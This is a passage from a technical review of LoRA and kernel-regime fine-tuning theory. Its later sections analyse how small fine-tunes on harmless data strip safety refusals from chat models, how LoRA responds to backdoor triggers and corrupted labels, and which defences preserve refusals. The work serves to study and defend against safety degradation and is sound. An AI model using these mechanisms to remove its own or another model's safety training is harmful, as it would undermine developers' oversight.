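The required rank grows only with the logarithm of $N$ and does not depend on the number of weights, but the constants are large. For 32 examples, $\epsilon=0.1$ and a 1% chance of failure, the bound requires a rank of about 5,700, which is more than the matrix's 4,096 columns. The guarantee therefore does not explain why ranks of 8 or 16 work. Cancellation across matrices is a more likely reason.

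Practical implementations also scale $A$ differently. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws the entries of $A$ uniformly between $-1/\sqrt n$ and $1/\sqrt n$, with $r=16$ and $\alpha=32$. For $n=4{,}096$ this makes the LoRA kernel about 190 times smaller than the full one. The scaling factor is proportional to $1/n$, so a matrix with twice as many inputs counts for half as much relative to the others. Raising the learning rate for all matrices can make up for the overall reduction, but not for this difference between them.

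As long as $B$ stays close to zero, $A$ hardly changes and the model is approximately linear in $B$. With a squared loss, training is then kernel regression with the projected kernel. In the two-prompt example from section 4, training raises the output on a third prompt by 0.67. If the projection reduced the kernel value between that prompt and the first training prompt from 1 to 0.7 and changed nothing else, the output would rise by 0.47. LoRA and full fine-tuning would still both fit the two training prompts perfectly.

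### When the argument applies

Keeping the kernel explains LoRA's success only if the kernel describes full fine-tuning in the first place. Malladi and colleagues state this condition and consider their theorem meaningful only for prompt-based fine-tuning with SGD. They compared the two methods on RoBERTa-base, and also ran kernel regression with each method's kernel. The scores with 64 examples per class were:

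| Task | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Full kernel | LoRA kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 89.7 | 90.0 | 89.2 | 89.2 |
| MR | 85.6 | 85.7 | 86.4 | 85.7 |
| CR | 94.3 | 93.9 | 93.7 | 93.6 |
| QNLI | 72.8 | 73.8 | 67.3 | 66.0 |
| RTE | 68.9 | 69.1 | 66.5 | 63.5 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 69.2 | 68.3 | 66.4 | 63.9 |

On the three sentiment tasks, LoRA, full fine-tuning and their respective kernels all perform nearly the same, as the theory predicts. On QNLI, LoRA still matches full fine-tuning, but both beat their kernels by more than five points, so something other than a preserved kernel must explain why they match.

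The condition is also not quite sufficient, because LoRA multiplies two trained factors and can leave the kernel regime even when full fine-tuning stays in it. Take a model with one weight, $f=\theta$, which is exactly linear under full fine-tuning. LoRA turns it into $f=\theta_0+ba$, with $b=0$ and $a=1$ at the start. When training has changed the output by $\Delta$, the kernel has grown from 1 to $\sqrt{1+4\Delta^2}$, which is 1.02 for a change of 0.1 and 6.1 for a change of 3. Malladi and colleagues prove that LoRA inherits kernel behaviour on natural tasks, but they let the rank grow in proportion to the width of the network, whereas developers keep it small.

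Adam causes a further problem because its early updates follow the signs of the gradients, which a random projection does not preserve. For an update on input $x'$, the sign-based kernel of section 4 contains $\langle x,\mathrm{sign}(x')\rangle$ under full fine-tuning. Under LoRA it contains $\langle Ax,\mathrm{sign}(Ax')\rangle$, which for a Gaussian $A$ is on average proportional to $\langle x,x'\rangle/\|x'\|$. With $x=(3,\,0.1)$ and $x'=(-0.1,\,2)$, the full fine-tuning term is −2.9, while $\langle x,x'\rangle/\|x'\|$ is −0.05. Adam can therefore give full fine-tuning and LoRA noticeably different kernels even if both stay in the kernel regime.

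### How much rank rules out bad minima

Jang, Lee and Ryu (2024), in *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima*, train both $A$ and $B$ instead of keeping $A$ fixed, and treat the network as linear in the product $BA$. The loss is convex in $BA$ but not jointly convex in $B$ and $A$, so gradient descent could in principle get stuck at a spurious local minimum, a point with lower loss than its surroundings but higher loss than the best solution.

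Their first theorem says that full fine-tuning of the linearised model has a solution whose rank satisfies

$$\frac{r(r+1)}{2}\le KN$$

for $N$ examples and $K$ outputs per example, provided a best solution exists. The proof counts dimensions. The training data determine only $KN$ numbers, the predictions. One can vary a solution of rank $r$ within a space of dimension $r(r+1)/2$, so if that exceeds $KN$, some variation leaves every prediction unchanged, and following it far enough lowers the rank.

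The second theorem concerns training. If $r(r+1)/2$ is greater than $KN$, then after adding a tiny random term to the loss, every point where gradient descent can settle is a global minimum, with probability one. The extra rank guarantees that at any such point, after a suitable rotation, one column of $B$ and the matching row of $A$ are zero.

Without weight decay, a short argument shows that a spare direction is enough. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $BA$. Changing the empty column to $tb$ and the empty row to $ta^{\top}$ changes the loss by about $t^2\,b^{\top}Ga$. If $G$ were not zero, some choice of $a$ and $b$ would make this change negative, and training could reduce the loss further. So $G$ must be zero, which for a convex loss means a global minimum.

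With 32 examples and two outputs, $KN$ is 64. Rank 10 gives 55 and rank 11 gives 66, so the theorem requires rank 11. With 10,000 examples and one output, it requires rank 141. The RoBERTa runs with penalised LoRA in section 5 used rank 8, and Liu and colleagues use rank 16. With one output, rank 16 satisfies the condition for at most 135 examples. So the theorem covers few-shot classification at common ranks, but not ordinary fine-tuning on thousands of examples.

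The theorem does not cover text generation, where every token of a training response is an example with one output per word in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 32,000, even a single 500-token response gives a $KN$ of 16 million and a required rank of 5,657, again more than a matrix with 4,096 columns can have. The condition is sufficient and may not be necessary, so LoRA's success at lower ranks does not contradict the theorem. However, the theorem cannot explain that success.

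In practice nobody adds the random term either. Jang and colleagues point out that their theorem does not strictly apply without it, and they read the result as showing that bad minima are not typical. They also prove that, with weight decay of a particular strength, the solution's excess test loss is of order $1/\sqrt N$. Weight decay on the two factors has the same effect as penalising the sum of the singular values of $BA$ (the amounts by which it stretches its main input directions), which favours low-rank solutions.

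The theorem does not bound training time. Jang and colleagues trained a linearised RoBERTa-base on six tasks with 32 examples each. All runs reached the same loss, but lower-rank runs took longer, and Jang and colleagues suspect that low rank creates flat regions. The experiment supports the theorem about minima, but because it used the linearised model instead of the network itself, it cannot test whether real LoRA training is in the kernel regime.

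### Low-rank training that is too large to linearise

A convergence proof without linearisation exists for a much simpler network. Dayi and Chen (2024), in *Gradient dynamics for low-rank fine-tuning beyond kernels*, study a two-layer network $f(x)=\lambda^{\top}\sigma(Mx)$ with $k$ hidden units, $d$ inputs and a fixed output layer $\lambda$. A "teacher" network, which provides the correct answers, has the same weights except for a change of rank one:

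$$M^*=M+\xi\,c\,u^{\top}$$

Here $c$ and $u$ have length one, and $\xi$ is the size of the change. For small $\xi$ the problem reduces to lazy training. Dayi and Chen let $\xi$ grow like $\sqrt k$, so the change is comparable in size to $M$ and a linear approximation fails.

They prove that online SGD, with a new example at every step, still finds the direction $u$. Reaching a squared cosine of $1-\epsilon$ with $u$ takes about $dk^4/\epsilon^4$ steps, up to logarithmic factors. Learning the teacher from scratch can take many more steps, so the pretrained weights help even where the kernel does not describe training.

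In LoRA's terms, $c$ corresponds to $B$ and $u^{\top}$ to $A$. Dayi and Chen freeze their estimate of $c$ at a random value and train only $u$. This is the opposite of the kernel account, in which $A$ stays random and $B$ is trained. They argue that finding $u$ is the hard part, because a linear method can recover $c$ once $u$ is known. If that holds in real networks, the kernel account leaves out the hardest part of LoRA training, which is learning $A$.

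However, the theorem makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the inputs are Gaussian, that $u$ is perpendicular to all the pretrained features, and that $c$ has random entries of equal size. This version also requires the pretrained features to be perpendicular to each other, but a second version relaxes that requirement. Without the assumption about $u$, the problem can have several equally good solutions, and the proof no longer works.

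*LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum* (2025) extends the analysis of minima beyond the kernel regime. Under assumptions that include a limit on the curvature of the loss in low-rank directions, training either reaches a low-rank global minimum or, in the words of the full title, "fails loudly". A developer could therefore notice a failed run and repeat it, but the result does not predict what the model will do on new prompts after a successful run.

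### Equal accuracy, different weights

The kernel account itself implies that LoRA and full fine-tuning reach different weights. Under plain gradient descent in the kernel regime, if full fine-tuning would change a matrix by $\Delta M$, the same output gradients make LoRA change it by $\Delta M\,A^{\top}A$. This replaces each input $x$ in the update with $A^{\top}Ax$. When the entries of $A$ have variance $1/r$, the inner product of $A^{\top}Ax$ with $x$ is roughly $\|x\|^2$, which is why the outputs agree. But $A^{\top}Ax$ is about $\sqrt{n/r}$ times as long as $x$ and points in a very different direction. With 4,096 columns and rank 16, it is about 16 times as long and has a cosine of only about 1/16 with $x$.

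In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) found large differences between the two methods in real models. They compared the singular vectors of each weight matrix, its main directions, before and after training. After LoRA, some of the strongest directions, which they call intruder dimensions, resembled none of the pretrained ones. Full fine-tuning almost never produced any among the top ten directions of a matrix. In Llama-2-7B, LoRA produced them at ranks up to at least 256, but not at rank 2,048 when trained on mathematics.

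Both methods had reached equivalent accuracy on six classification tasks with RoBERTa-base, so a difference in fit does not explain the contrast there. Given the calculation above, the difference in weights does not by itself show that either run left the kernel regime. Movement of $A$ may contribute to the contrast, since Shuttleworth and colleagues found fewer intruder dimensions when they trained only $B$, which the kernel account assumes LoRA effectively does.

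Compared with full fine-tuning, LoRA usually caused the model to forget less of what it had learned in pretraining, but it could cause more forgetting at high learning rates. In one set of RoBERTa runs, the number of intruder dimensions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting and no significant correlation with test accuracy. Setting $\alpha=8$ instead of $\alpha=2r$ gave equivalent accuracy on the fine-tuning task but led to more intruder dimensions and more forgetting.

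Shuttleworth and colleagues tested whether intruder dimensions cause forgetting by shrinking the strongest one in each matrix after training. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics at rank 256, shrinking these dimensions to 30% of their size reduced forgetting by a third and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. Shrinking pretrained directions of similar strength made forgetting worse. These results are much better evidence of a causal link than the correlation is.

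LoRA's advantage also disappeared when RoBERTa was trained on six tasks in a row, with each adapter merged into the weights before the next task started. Intruder dimensions accumulated, and performance on earlier tasks fell faster than under full fine-tuning. A kernel computed once at the pretrained weights cannot describe such a sequence well if each merge changes the gradients that the next task starts from.

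Researchers also disagree about how often LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning. Zheng and Proutiere (2026), in *Curvature-Guided LoRA*, say that a gap in speed and final performance persists, and they propose choosing LoRA's starting factors so that its predictions match those of full fine-tuning. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that LoRA is more sensitive to the learning rate, so some comparisons may have used a rate that put it at a disadvantage.

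### LoRA in reinforcement learning

LoRA seems to match full fine-tuning most easily in reinforcement learning. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by John Schulman and others at Thinking Machines, found that it did so even at small ranks. LoRA did worse with adapters only on the attention layers, even with the same number of trained parameters. The company's *LoRA Primer* recommends a learning rate about ten times as high as for full fine-tuning.

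mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, a public code repository, confirmed the match in small-scale runs with both supervised and reinforcement learning, and also found a best learning rate about ten times as high. For RLHF, *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review, cites a study in which LoRA with PPO matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning of LLaMA-7B. *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization* is more cautious. It says that LoRA matches full fine-tuning "in certain cases" and that its behaviour in RLVR is less well understood than in SFT.

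Thinking Machines explain their result by the amount of information in the reward, not by the kernel. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit per response, so 100,000 responses provide at most 100,000 bits. Rank-1 adapters on 224 matrices of size 4,096 × 4,096 have 1.8 million parameters, which is more than enough to store that much information. This argument holds whether or not the features change. But it shows only that a small adapter could store the information in the rewards, not that training will find suitable parameter values.

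Liu and colleagues compared how LoRA adapters change under SFT and GRPO on mathematics problems, using eight Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. If $A$ never moved, the input directions of $BA$ would stay fixed and only its output directions, which come from $B$, could turn. The output directions generally turned more than the input directions. When the researchers started with $A$ at zero and $B$ random, the input directions turned more. These results roughly fit the kernel account, though $A$ could also change a great deal by stretching some of its directions without turning them.

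Under GRPO, the update became concentrated in fewer directions at every learning rate, but under SFT at moderate learning rates, it spread out after about 25 steps. At low learning rates, the directions also turned much faster under GRPO than under SFT.

To find the cause, Liu and colleagues trained models on their own stored responses, with or without subtracting each group's average reward. LoRA behaved as it does in SFT without the subtraction and as it does in GRPO with it. The gradients of responses to the same prompt have a large common part, and subtracting the average cancels most of it, leaving the differences between good and bad answers. In their mathematical model, which trains both LoRA factors, gradient noise spreads the update over more directions, and this effect grows with the square of the learning rate. The smooth gradient flow of section 1 has no such term, so it could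 not reproduce the difference between SFT and GRPO even with the exact kernel at every moment.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, compares the weights after the two methods. LoRA moved them about seven times less in total than full fine-tuning and left the output layer and token embeddings unchanged. No weight in either run changed by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the starting weights. In the calculation above, by contrast, LoRA needs a longer update than full fine-tuning for the same effect. However, that calculation assumes gradient descent and equal changes in the outputs, whereas Adam moves nearly every weight it trains by a similar amount, so training more weights produces a larger total change.

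Most of these comparisons use rewards or accuracy. A stricter test would be to train both from the same model to the same reward, then compare their token probabilities on prompts outside the training data with the predictions from each starting kernel.

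## Why small fine-tunes can undo safety training

Chat models that refuse dangerous requests often stop refusing after a developer fine-tunes them on harmless data. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 6% of harmful test requests before fine-tuning, and to 75% after full fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instructions. (Section 3 described a related loss under DPO.) Kernel theory offers an explanation with three premises:

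1. Safety training changed the model only slightly.
2. The gradients of ordinary training examples overlap with the gradients that control refusals.
3. Near the starting weights, outputs change linearly with the weights.

If all three hold, a small update, even a low-rank one, can reverse the effect of safety training.

### The argument in the kernel regime

Let $m$ be the refusal margin on a dangerous prompt: the logit of the token that opens a refusal minus the logit of the token that opens a compliant answer. Suppose safety training moves the weights by a vector $s$ and raises the margin from $-m_0$ to $m_1$. If the margin is linear in the weights, it has a constant gradient $q$, and $m_0+m_1=\langle q,s\rangle\le\|q\|\,\|s\|$. The shortest weight change that brings the margin back to zero then has length

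$$\frac{m_1}{\|q\|}\le\frac{m_1}{m_0+m_1}\,\|s\|$$

If safety training raised the refusal margin from −2 to 4, the shortest update that cancels the refusal is at most two thirds as long as the update made by safety training. In the feed-forward matrices of the last layer, this shortest update has rank one, so a LoRA adapter can represent it.

Such an update exists, but ordinary training also has to move towards it. Under gradient flow on examples with losses $\ell_u$, the margin changes at the rate

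$$\frac{dm}{dt}=-\sum_u\langle q,\nabla\ell_u\rangle$$

so it falls only if the sum is positive. The second premise therefore has to provide an overlap with the right sign.

By the same argument, a small update on refusals should restore them. Guo and colleagues found that after a fine-tune on 100 ordinary examples, 10 safety examples brought the rate of unsafe answers back to 0%. After a fine-tune on 5,000 ordinary examples, 50 safety examples were enough.

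### How much does safety training change?

The best evidence for the first premise comes from models' outputs. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) fed harmful answers to the chat and pretrained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, and measured the KL divergence between the two versions' predictions at each token. The divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later on. The researchers call this pattern, in which training mostly changes how an answer begins, shallow safety alignment.

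A pretrained model needs little more than a refusal at the start of its answer to appear safe. Pretrained Llama gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test requests, but to only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Reinforcement learning also does little to train the model beyond this opening. Once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it almost never samples a harmful opening, so the reward has little effect on what would follow one.

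These measurements compare predictions, and changing them at a few positions could still require a large change in the weights. They also compare chat models with pretrained ones, so they include the effects of all the training in between.

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, studied the change $\Delta M$ that safety training makes to a feed-forward matrix. They trained small transformers on an artificial language with safe and unsafe instructions, then checked some of their findings on Llama models. The strongest input directions of $\Delta M$ responded to unsafe prompts and hardly at all to safe ones, and its outputs lay mostly in directions that the original matrix does not produce. They call the change minimal, but this evidence supports claims about its direction more strongly than claims about its size.

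A change this specialised is a problem for the second premise. Gradient descent on ordinary prompts changes the matrix by a sum of terms $d_u x_u^{\top}$, where $x_u$ is the input to the matrix and $d_u$ is a vector of output corrections. If $v$ is an input direction that appears only in unsafe prompts, every $\langle x_u,v\rangle$ is close to zero. The ordinary update then has almost no effect along $v$, so the safety change remains. Training on ordinary prompts could still outweigh it by changing the matrix along directions that safe and unsafe prompts share.

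### Do ordinary examples push against refusals?

A random update would overlap negligibly with the directions that refusals depend on. If there were eight such directions in a model with 8 billion weights, about a billionth of the update's squared length would lie in them. An overlap large enough to matter must therefore have a systematic cause.

Small fine-tunes may undo safety training by changing the first token of the answer. Harmless training examples almost never open with a refusal, so training raises the logits of other openings. Chat prompts end with the same formatting, so their embeddings at the last position are probably similar. If they are, the result in section 7 implies that the output-layer part of the change also raises those logits after dangerous prompts. If refusing and complying are the only two options and the logit for refusing is 4 higher, the model refuses 98% of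 the time. If each of 100 examples lowers this margin by 0.05, the margin falls to −1 and the refusal rate to 27%.

*What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024) reports that harmless-looking examples whose gradients resemble those of harmful data damage safety more than randomly chosen examples do. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that safety gradients occupy a low-rank subspace and conflict with the gradients of the fine-tuning task, and that the two are strongly negatively correlated when the fine-tuning objective is harmful.

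Guo and colleagues tested whether this conflict is necessary. They used two published methods to rank ordinary instructions by conflict, then fine-tuned on the 100 that ranked lowest. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer.

| Starting model | Before | 100 random examples | Low conflict, first method | Low conflict, second method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6.2 | 76.2 | 52.7 | 66.7 |
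| With 256 more safety examples | 0 | 83.0 | 54.2 | 61.8 |
| With 10,000 more safety examples | 0 | 63.4 | 54.6 | 70.6 |

Choosing low-conflict data helped in five of the six comparisons, but fine-tuning still removed most refusals. Guo and colleagues conclude that gradient conflict affects how severe the loss is but is not necessary for it. The claim that it is not necessary is too strong, because the examples were only ranked relative to each other, and even the lowest-ranked ones may have gradients that conflict with refusal.

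These runs used few examples, but the same training on 100 random examples lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.6 to 55.0. An update that damages general knowledge this much may be well outside the region where a linear approximation holds.

The same study helps explain why a few examples can affect so many refusals. It uses the Fisher matrix, the average of $\varphi_i\varphi_i^{\top}$, where $\varphi_i$ is the gradient of the log-probability of refusal $i$. For $N$ refusals, its nonzero eigenvalues are those of the matrix with entries $\langle\varphi_i,\varphi_j\rangle/N$, so it contains the same information as a kernel between refusals. The largest eigenvalue made up 49% of the sum of the top 64 for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) similarly finds that the gradient of a single refusal closely approximates that of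 a whole batch. An update that changes the log-probability of one refusal will therefore tend to change the others too. Some of this concentration may arise because refusals, unlike answers to science questions, use nearly the same words every time. A control with harmless answers that all share an opening would show how much of it is specific to safety.

Guo and colleagues also treat the size of the largest eigenvalue as evidence. Safety training reduced it by a factor of about 100 in most layers. Fine-tuning then raised it 11-fold in one matrix of the last layer, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. However, every $\varphi_i$ contains the model's prediction error. If safety training reduces a typical error from 0.5 to 0.05, the eigenvalue falls a hundredfold even if the kernel stays the same, and it rises again when refusals become less certain. Changes in prediction error don't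 explain why the eigenvalue kept falling in the middle layers as it rose in the last ones, so the location of the change is more informative than its size.

### Refusals that are outweighed

Guo and colleagues applied the output layer to the activations of each layer in the fine-tuned model. The logits for refusal words still rose towards the end of the network, but those for compliant openings rose earlier and further. This would be expected if ordinary training mainly strengthens other openings and leaves the safety change in place.

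Guo and colleagues then copied activations between the two models at the position where the answer starts. Putting the safety-trained model's final-layer activations into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the refusal margin. They conclude that the last layer's computation is the main cause of the change. But this copy replaces the entire hidden embedding, including everything earlier layers contributed. Only the final normalisation and the output layer come afterwards, so a nearly complete recovery mainly shows that those two changed little. Their finding that copying earlier layers had less effect is better evidence for a late cause.

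The 96.9% result matters for the simplified models because a last-layer model attributes the whole loss of refusals to $W$, while changes in $W$ could explain only about 3% of it in this run. The feature part must account for nearly all the rest. The first-token mechanism can still correctly describe which tokens gain, but the gain did not come through the output layer.

In a further test, starting answers with the refusal prefix "I'm sorry" cut the rate of unsafe answers from 85.7% to 34.9% in one fine-tuned model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. Guo and colleagues infer that fine-tuning leaves safety-relevant representations intact. However, Qi and colleagues found that refusal prefixes had the same effect on pretrained models, so the drop could occur even if nothing learned in safety training had survived.

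*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah et al., 2025) reports that, in five Llama and Qwen models, directions that amplify safe behaviour also amplify useful behaviour, and safe and unsafe prompts activate overlapping representations. This is compatible with the low-rank results if refusals depend on a few directions that ordinary tasks also use, which would directly support the second premise.

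### The curvature objection

A first-order analysis treats a fine-tune as safe if its gradient has no overlap with the directions that control refusals. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that this is false reassurance, because the gradient turns as the weights move. For gradient flow from $\theta_0$,

$$\theta(t)-\theta_0=-t\,g+\frac{t^2}{2}Hg+O(t^3)$$

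where $g$ is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives. Even if $g$ avoids the sensitive directions, $Hg$ may point into them.

A model with two weights shows the effect. Let the task output be $f=a(1+b)$ and the refusal margin $m=4-20b$, with $a=b=0$ at the start. The gradient of $f$ is $(1,0)$ and that of $m$ is $(0,-20)$, so the kernel between them is zero. Training towards a target with a squared loss ends as follows:

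| | Target 0.1 | Target 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Final value of $b$ | 0.005 | 0.27 |
| Final refusal margin | 3.90 | −1.44 |
| Margin in the linearised model | 4 | 4 |

As soon as $a$ grows, raising $b$ also helps the task, and the margin starts to fall. When the target is ten times as far away, $b$ moves 55 times as far. The linearised model is nearly right for the small fine-tune but does not predict the loss of refusals in the larger one.

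Springer and colleagues prove a general version. They use the Fisher matrix $F$ to measure how much a weight change damages safety, and write $P$ for the projection onto its leading directions. If $\epsilon$ bounds the initial overlap and $\gamma$ is the strength of the push from curvature, then for short times

$$\|F^{1/2}P(\theta(t)-\theta_0)\|\ge\frac{\gamma}{2}t^2-\epsilon t-O(t^3)$$

The damage is roughly half the square of the left-hand side, so they conclude that it grows at least as fast as $t^4$. This conclusion needs one more step, because their formula for the damage has an error of order $\|\theta-\theta_0\|^3$, which can be of order $t^3$ since the weights move in proportion to $t$. For small $t$, $t^3$ is larger than $t^4$, so the law holds only if the cubic error cancels or is very small. The proof also assumes that the starting model is already optimal for safety.

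The experiments do not test the central claim, because calculating the curvature term would have taken too much compute. Springer and colleagues instead computed an overlap score, $\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta$, from the weight changes of finished fine-tunes of Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. Under full fine-tuning, the score separated most of the harmless datasets from the damaging ones, which included bad medical and financial advice of the kind that can cause emergent misalignment. Under LoRA, it did not clearly track harm. Even under full fine-tuning, a high score shows only that the weights ended up in sensitive directions, which they could have reached in a straight line.

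The results also don't support the paper's description of the damage as structurally inevitable. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, LoRA training on mathematics problems raised Qwen's score from 1.24 to 3.63, but Llama's barely changed, from 1.11 to 1.10. Researchers could test whether curvature causes the damage by measuring the overlap between the task gradient and the refusal gradient throughout a run. If it does, the overlap should start near zero and grow before refusals fail.

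### Does LoRA protect refusals?

Guo and colleagues found large differences between LoRA and full fine-tuning in how many refusals they remove. In section 9, LoRA's kernel was a random projection of the full one. If that is the only difference that matters, the two methods should remove about the same number of refusals once they fit the training data equally well. The table again gives percentages of unsafe answers.

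| Starting model | Full, 100 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | Full, 5,000 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 75.4 | 2.4 | 71.2 | 44.8 |
| Llama with 10,000 more safety examples | 59.6 | 11.0 | 67.6 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63.6 | 4.5 | 57.9 | 9.1 |
| Qwen with 10,000 more safety examples | 67.5 | 2.5 | 57.6 | 16.7 |

LoRA's advantage may come partly from training less. Its learning rate was four times that of full fine-tuning, but the studies in section 9 found that LoRA's best rate is about ten times that of full fine-tuning. On 100 examples, LoRA also left Llama's MMLU score almost unchanged, at 68.2. The increase at 5,000 examples fits this explanation, but only a comparison at equal training loss could confirm it.

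In *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used the kernel to study the related question of how LoRA responds to corrupted training data. They assume an infinitely wide network whose kernel never changes. They first let LoRA and full fine-tuning differ in only one layer, then extend the result to all linear layers. With the usual initialisation of LoRA's matrix $A$, $A^{\top}A$ has $r$ eigenvalues near one third, and the rest are zero. The projection therefore makes LoRA's kernel smaller than the full one in every direction. Liang and colleagues infer that LoRA is less vulnerable than full fine-tuning to hidden triggers, which make a model misbehave only when a certain pattern appears, but more vulnerable to random wrong labels.

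Results from BERT-large, an older language model, on six classification tasks mostly matched the theory. LoRA resisted triggers better than full fine-tuning, by up to 30% on two tasks, but lost more accuracy to wrong labels. A higher rank reversed both tendencies. The theory also predicted that the initial variance of $A$ would matter for both kinds of corruption, but it made little difference for wrong labels. Liang and colleagues suggest this is because the kernel changes during training, whereas their theory assumes it stays fixed.

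Their explanation has a weakness even within the kernel regime. A higher learning rate can make up for an overall reduction in the kernel, and in the experiments low-rank LoRA used ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning. The restriction to $r$ directions remains, but a separate informal argument is needed to explain why it helps against triggers and hurts with wrong labels. The analysis doesn't cover the loss of refusals after harmless fine-tuning, where the data contain neither triggers nor wrong labels.

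### Protecting the first tokens

If safety depends mainly on how an answer begins, developers can limit how far fine-tuning changes those tokens. Qi and colleagues multiply the usual SFT gradient at position $t$ by

$$w_t=2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the model before fine-tuning. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the training token becomes more likely than it was. They set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 after that. If a token's log-probability has risen by 1, its gradient keeps 24% of its strength at $\beta_t=2$ and 95% at $\beta_t=0.1$. The method leaves the kernel alone and weakens the pull on the contexts where refusals begin.

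For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the results on three harmless datasets were:

| Dataset | Unsafe answers, ordinary SFT | Unsafe answers, constrained | Task score, ordinary SFT | Task score, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The rate before fine-tuning was 1.5%. The constraint preserved most refusals but somewhat reduced performance in mathematics. It was hardly necessary for Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, since ordinary SFT never raised that model's rate above 2.9%.

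Another option is to make the original safety training deeper. Qi and colleagues trained Llama on 256 examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal, mixed with ordinary instructions. The model's predictions then differed from the pretrained model's much further into harmful answers, and it kept more of its refusals when later fine-tuned on harmless data. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that DPO in stages deepened safety training in a similar way. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average suppression of unsafe tokens rose from 3.3 to 9.0.

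### Removing the harmful part of each update

The second premise suggests a defence that subtracts the task gradient's component along the refusal gradient $q$ before each step. If the defence recomputes $q$ every time, the margin's rate of change under gradient flow is $\langle q,d\theta/dt\rangle=0$, however curved the loss is. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* argues for estimating the safety direction at every step and finds that a single example can be enough for the estimate.

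Springer and colleagues say that projection methods give only temporary protection, but their theorem describes unconstrained training. If a developer removes the same subspace from every update, the weights cannot move along it. Safety can then degrade only if the directions that matter for it change, which the developer can address by recomputing them. In the two-weight example, removing the $b$ component from each step still lets $a$ reach the target of 1, and the margin stays at 4.

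Safe and useful behaviour may not separate so cleanly in real models. If they share directions, as Ponkshe and colleagues report, every projection also removes some of what the model needs to learn for the task.

Under the curvature account, methods that seek flatter regions of the loss might help preserve safety training. Guo and colleagues tried one such method, adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation. With 100 examples, it lowered Qwen's rate of unsafe answers from 63.6% to 32.7%, but Llama's only from 75.4% to 63.3%. With 5,000 examples, it gave almost no protection to either model.

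Developers can also repair a model afterwards by training it on a few refusals, which is enough to restore the behaviour. The repair usually had little effect on other abilities, but it lowered accuracy on a reading test by 10.6 points in one Llama model that had been through the 5,000-example fine-tune.

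## Behaviour that fixed-feature and linearised models fail to predict

In the two-weight refusal example, fine-tuning changed an output for which the linearised model predicted no change. Surprising results in real models are rarely this clear-cut. Many could have happened with a frozen kernel, so a surprising result does not by itself show that features changed.

### What a frozen kernel rules out

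If the kernel and the training data stay fixed, three things cannot happen under gradient flow:

1. A direction of learning speeds up. With a squared loss, the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\mu$ always shrinks at the relative rate $\mu$.
2. Two inputs become more alike. A given push on one prompt's logits has the same effect on another prompt at the end of training as at the start.
3. Training changes the output for an input whose kernel values with all the training inputs are zero.

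For SFT, the first restriction takes a different form, because the push on each token changes during training. The linearised model's loss is convex in the weights, so its matrix of second derivatives $H$ has no negative eigenvalues, and

$$\frac{d}{dt}\|\nabla\mathcal L\|^2=-2\,\nabla\mathcal L^{\top}H\,\nabla\mathcal L\le 0$$

The gradient over the whole dataset can therefore never get longer.

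The third restriction concerns the gradients of outputs, but researchers usually compare gradients of the loss, which also depend on the current errors. In the two-prompt example from section 4, the first output starts 1 too low and the second starts correct. Suppose a third prompt has a kernel value of 0 with the first prompt and 1 with the second. Its loss gradient has no overlap with the training gradient at first, because the second prompt, the only one with which it has a nonzero kernel value, has no error. But training then pushes the second output too high, and correcting that error also lowers the third output, which ends 0.33 below where it started. So even with a frozen kernel, transfer can occur later when the loss gradients have zero overlap at the start.

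These restrictions suggest sorting behaviours into three groups. A simple model excludes a behaviour if no choice of its fixed quantities could produce it. A behaviour is unpredicted if some frozen kernel could produce it but nobody has shown that the real starting kernel does. A behaviour is compatible with the simple model if a frozen kernel produces it under ordinary conditions, or if measurements at the starting weights help predict it.

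### Abrupt changes from a steady logit

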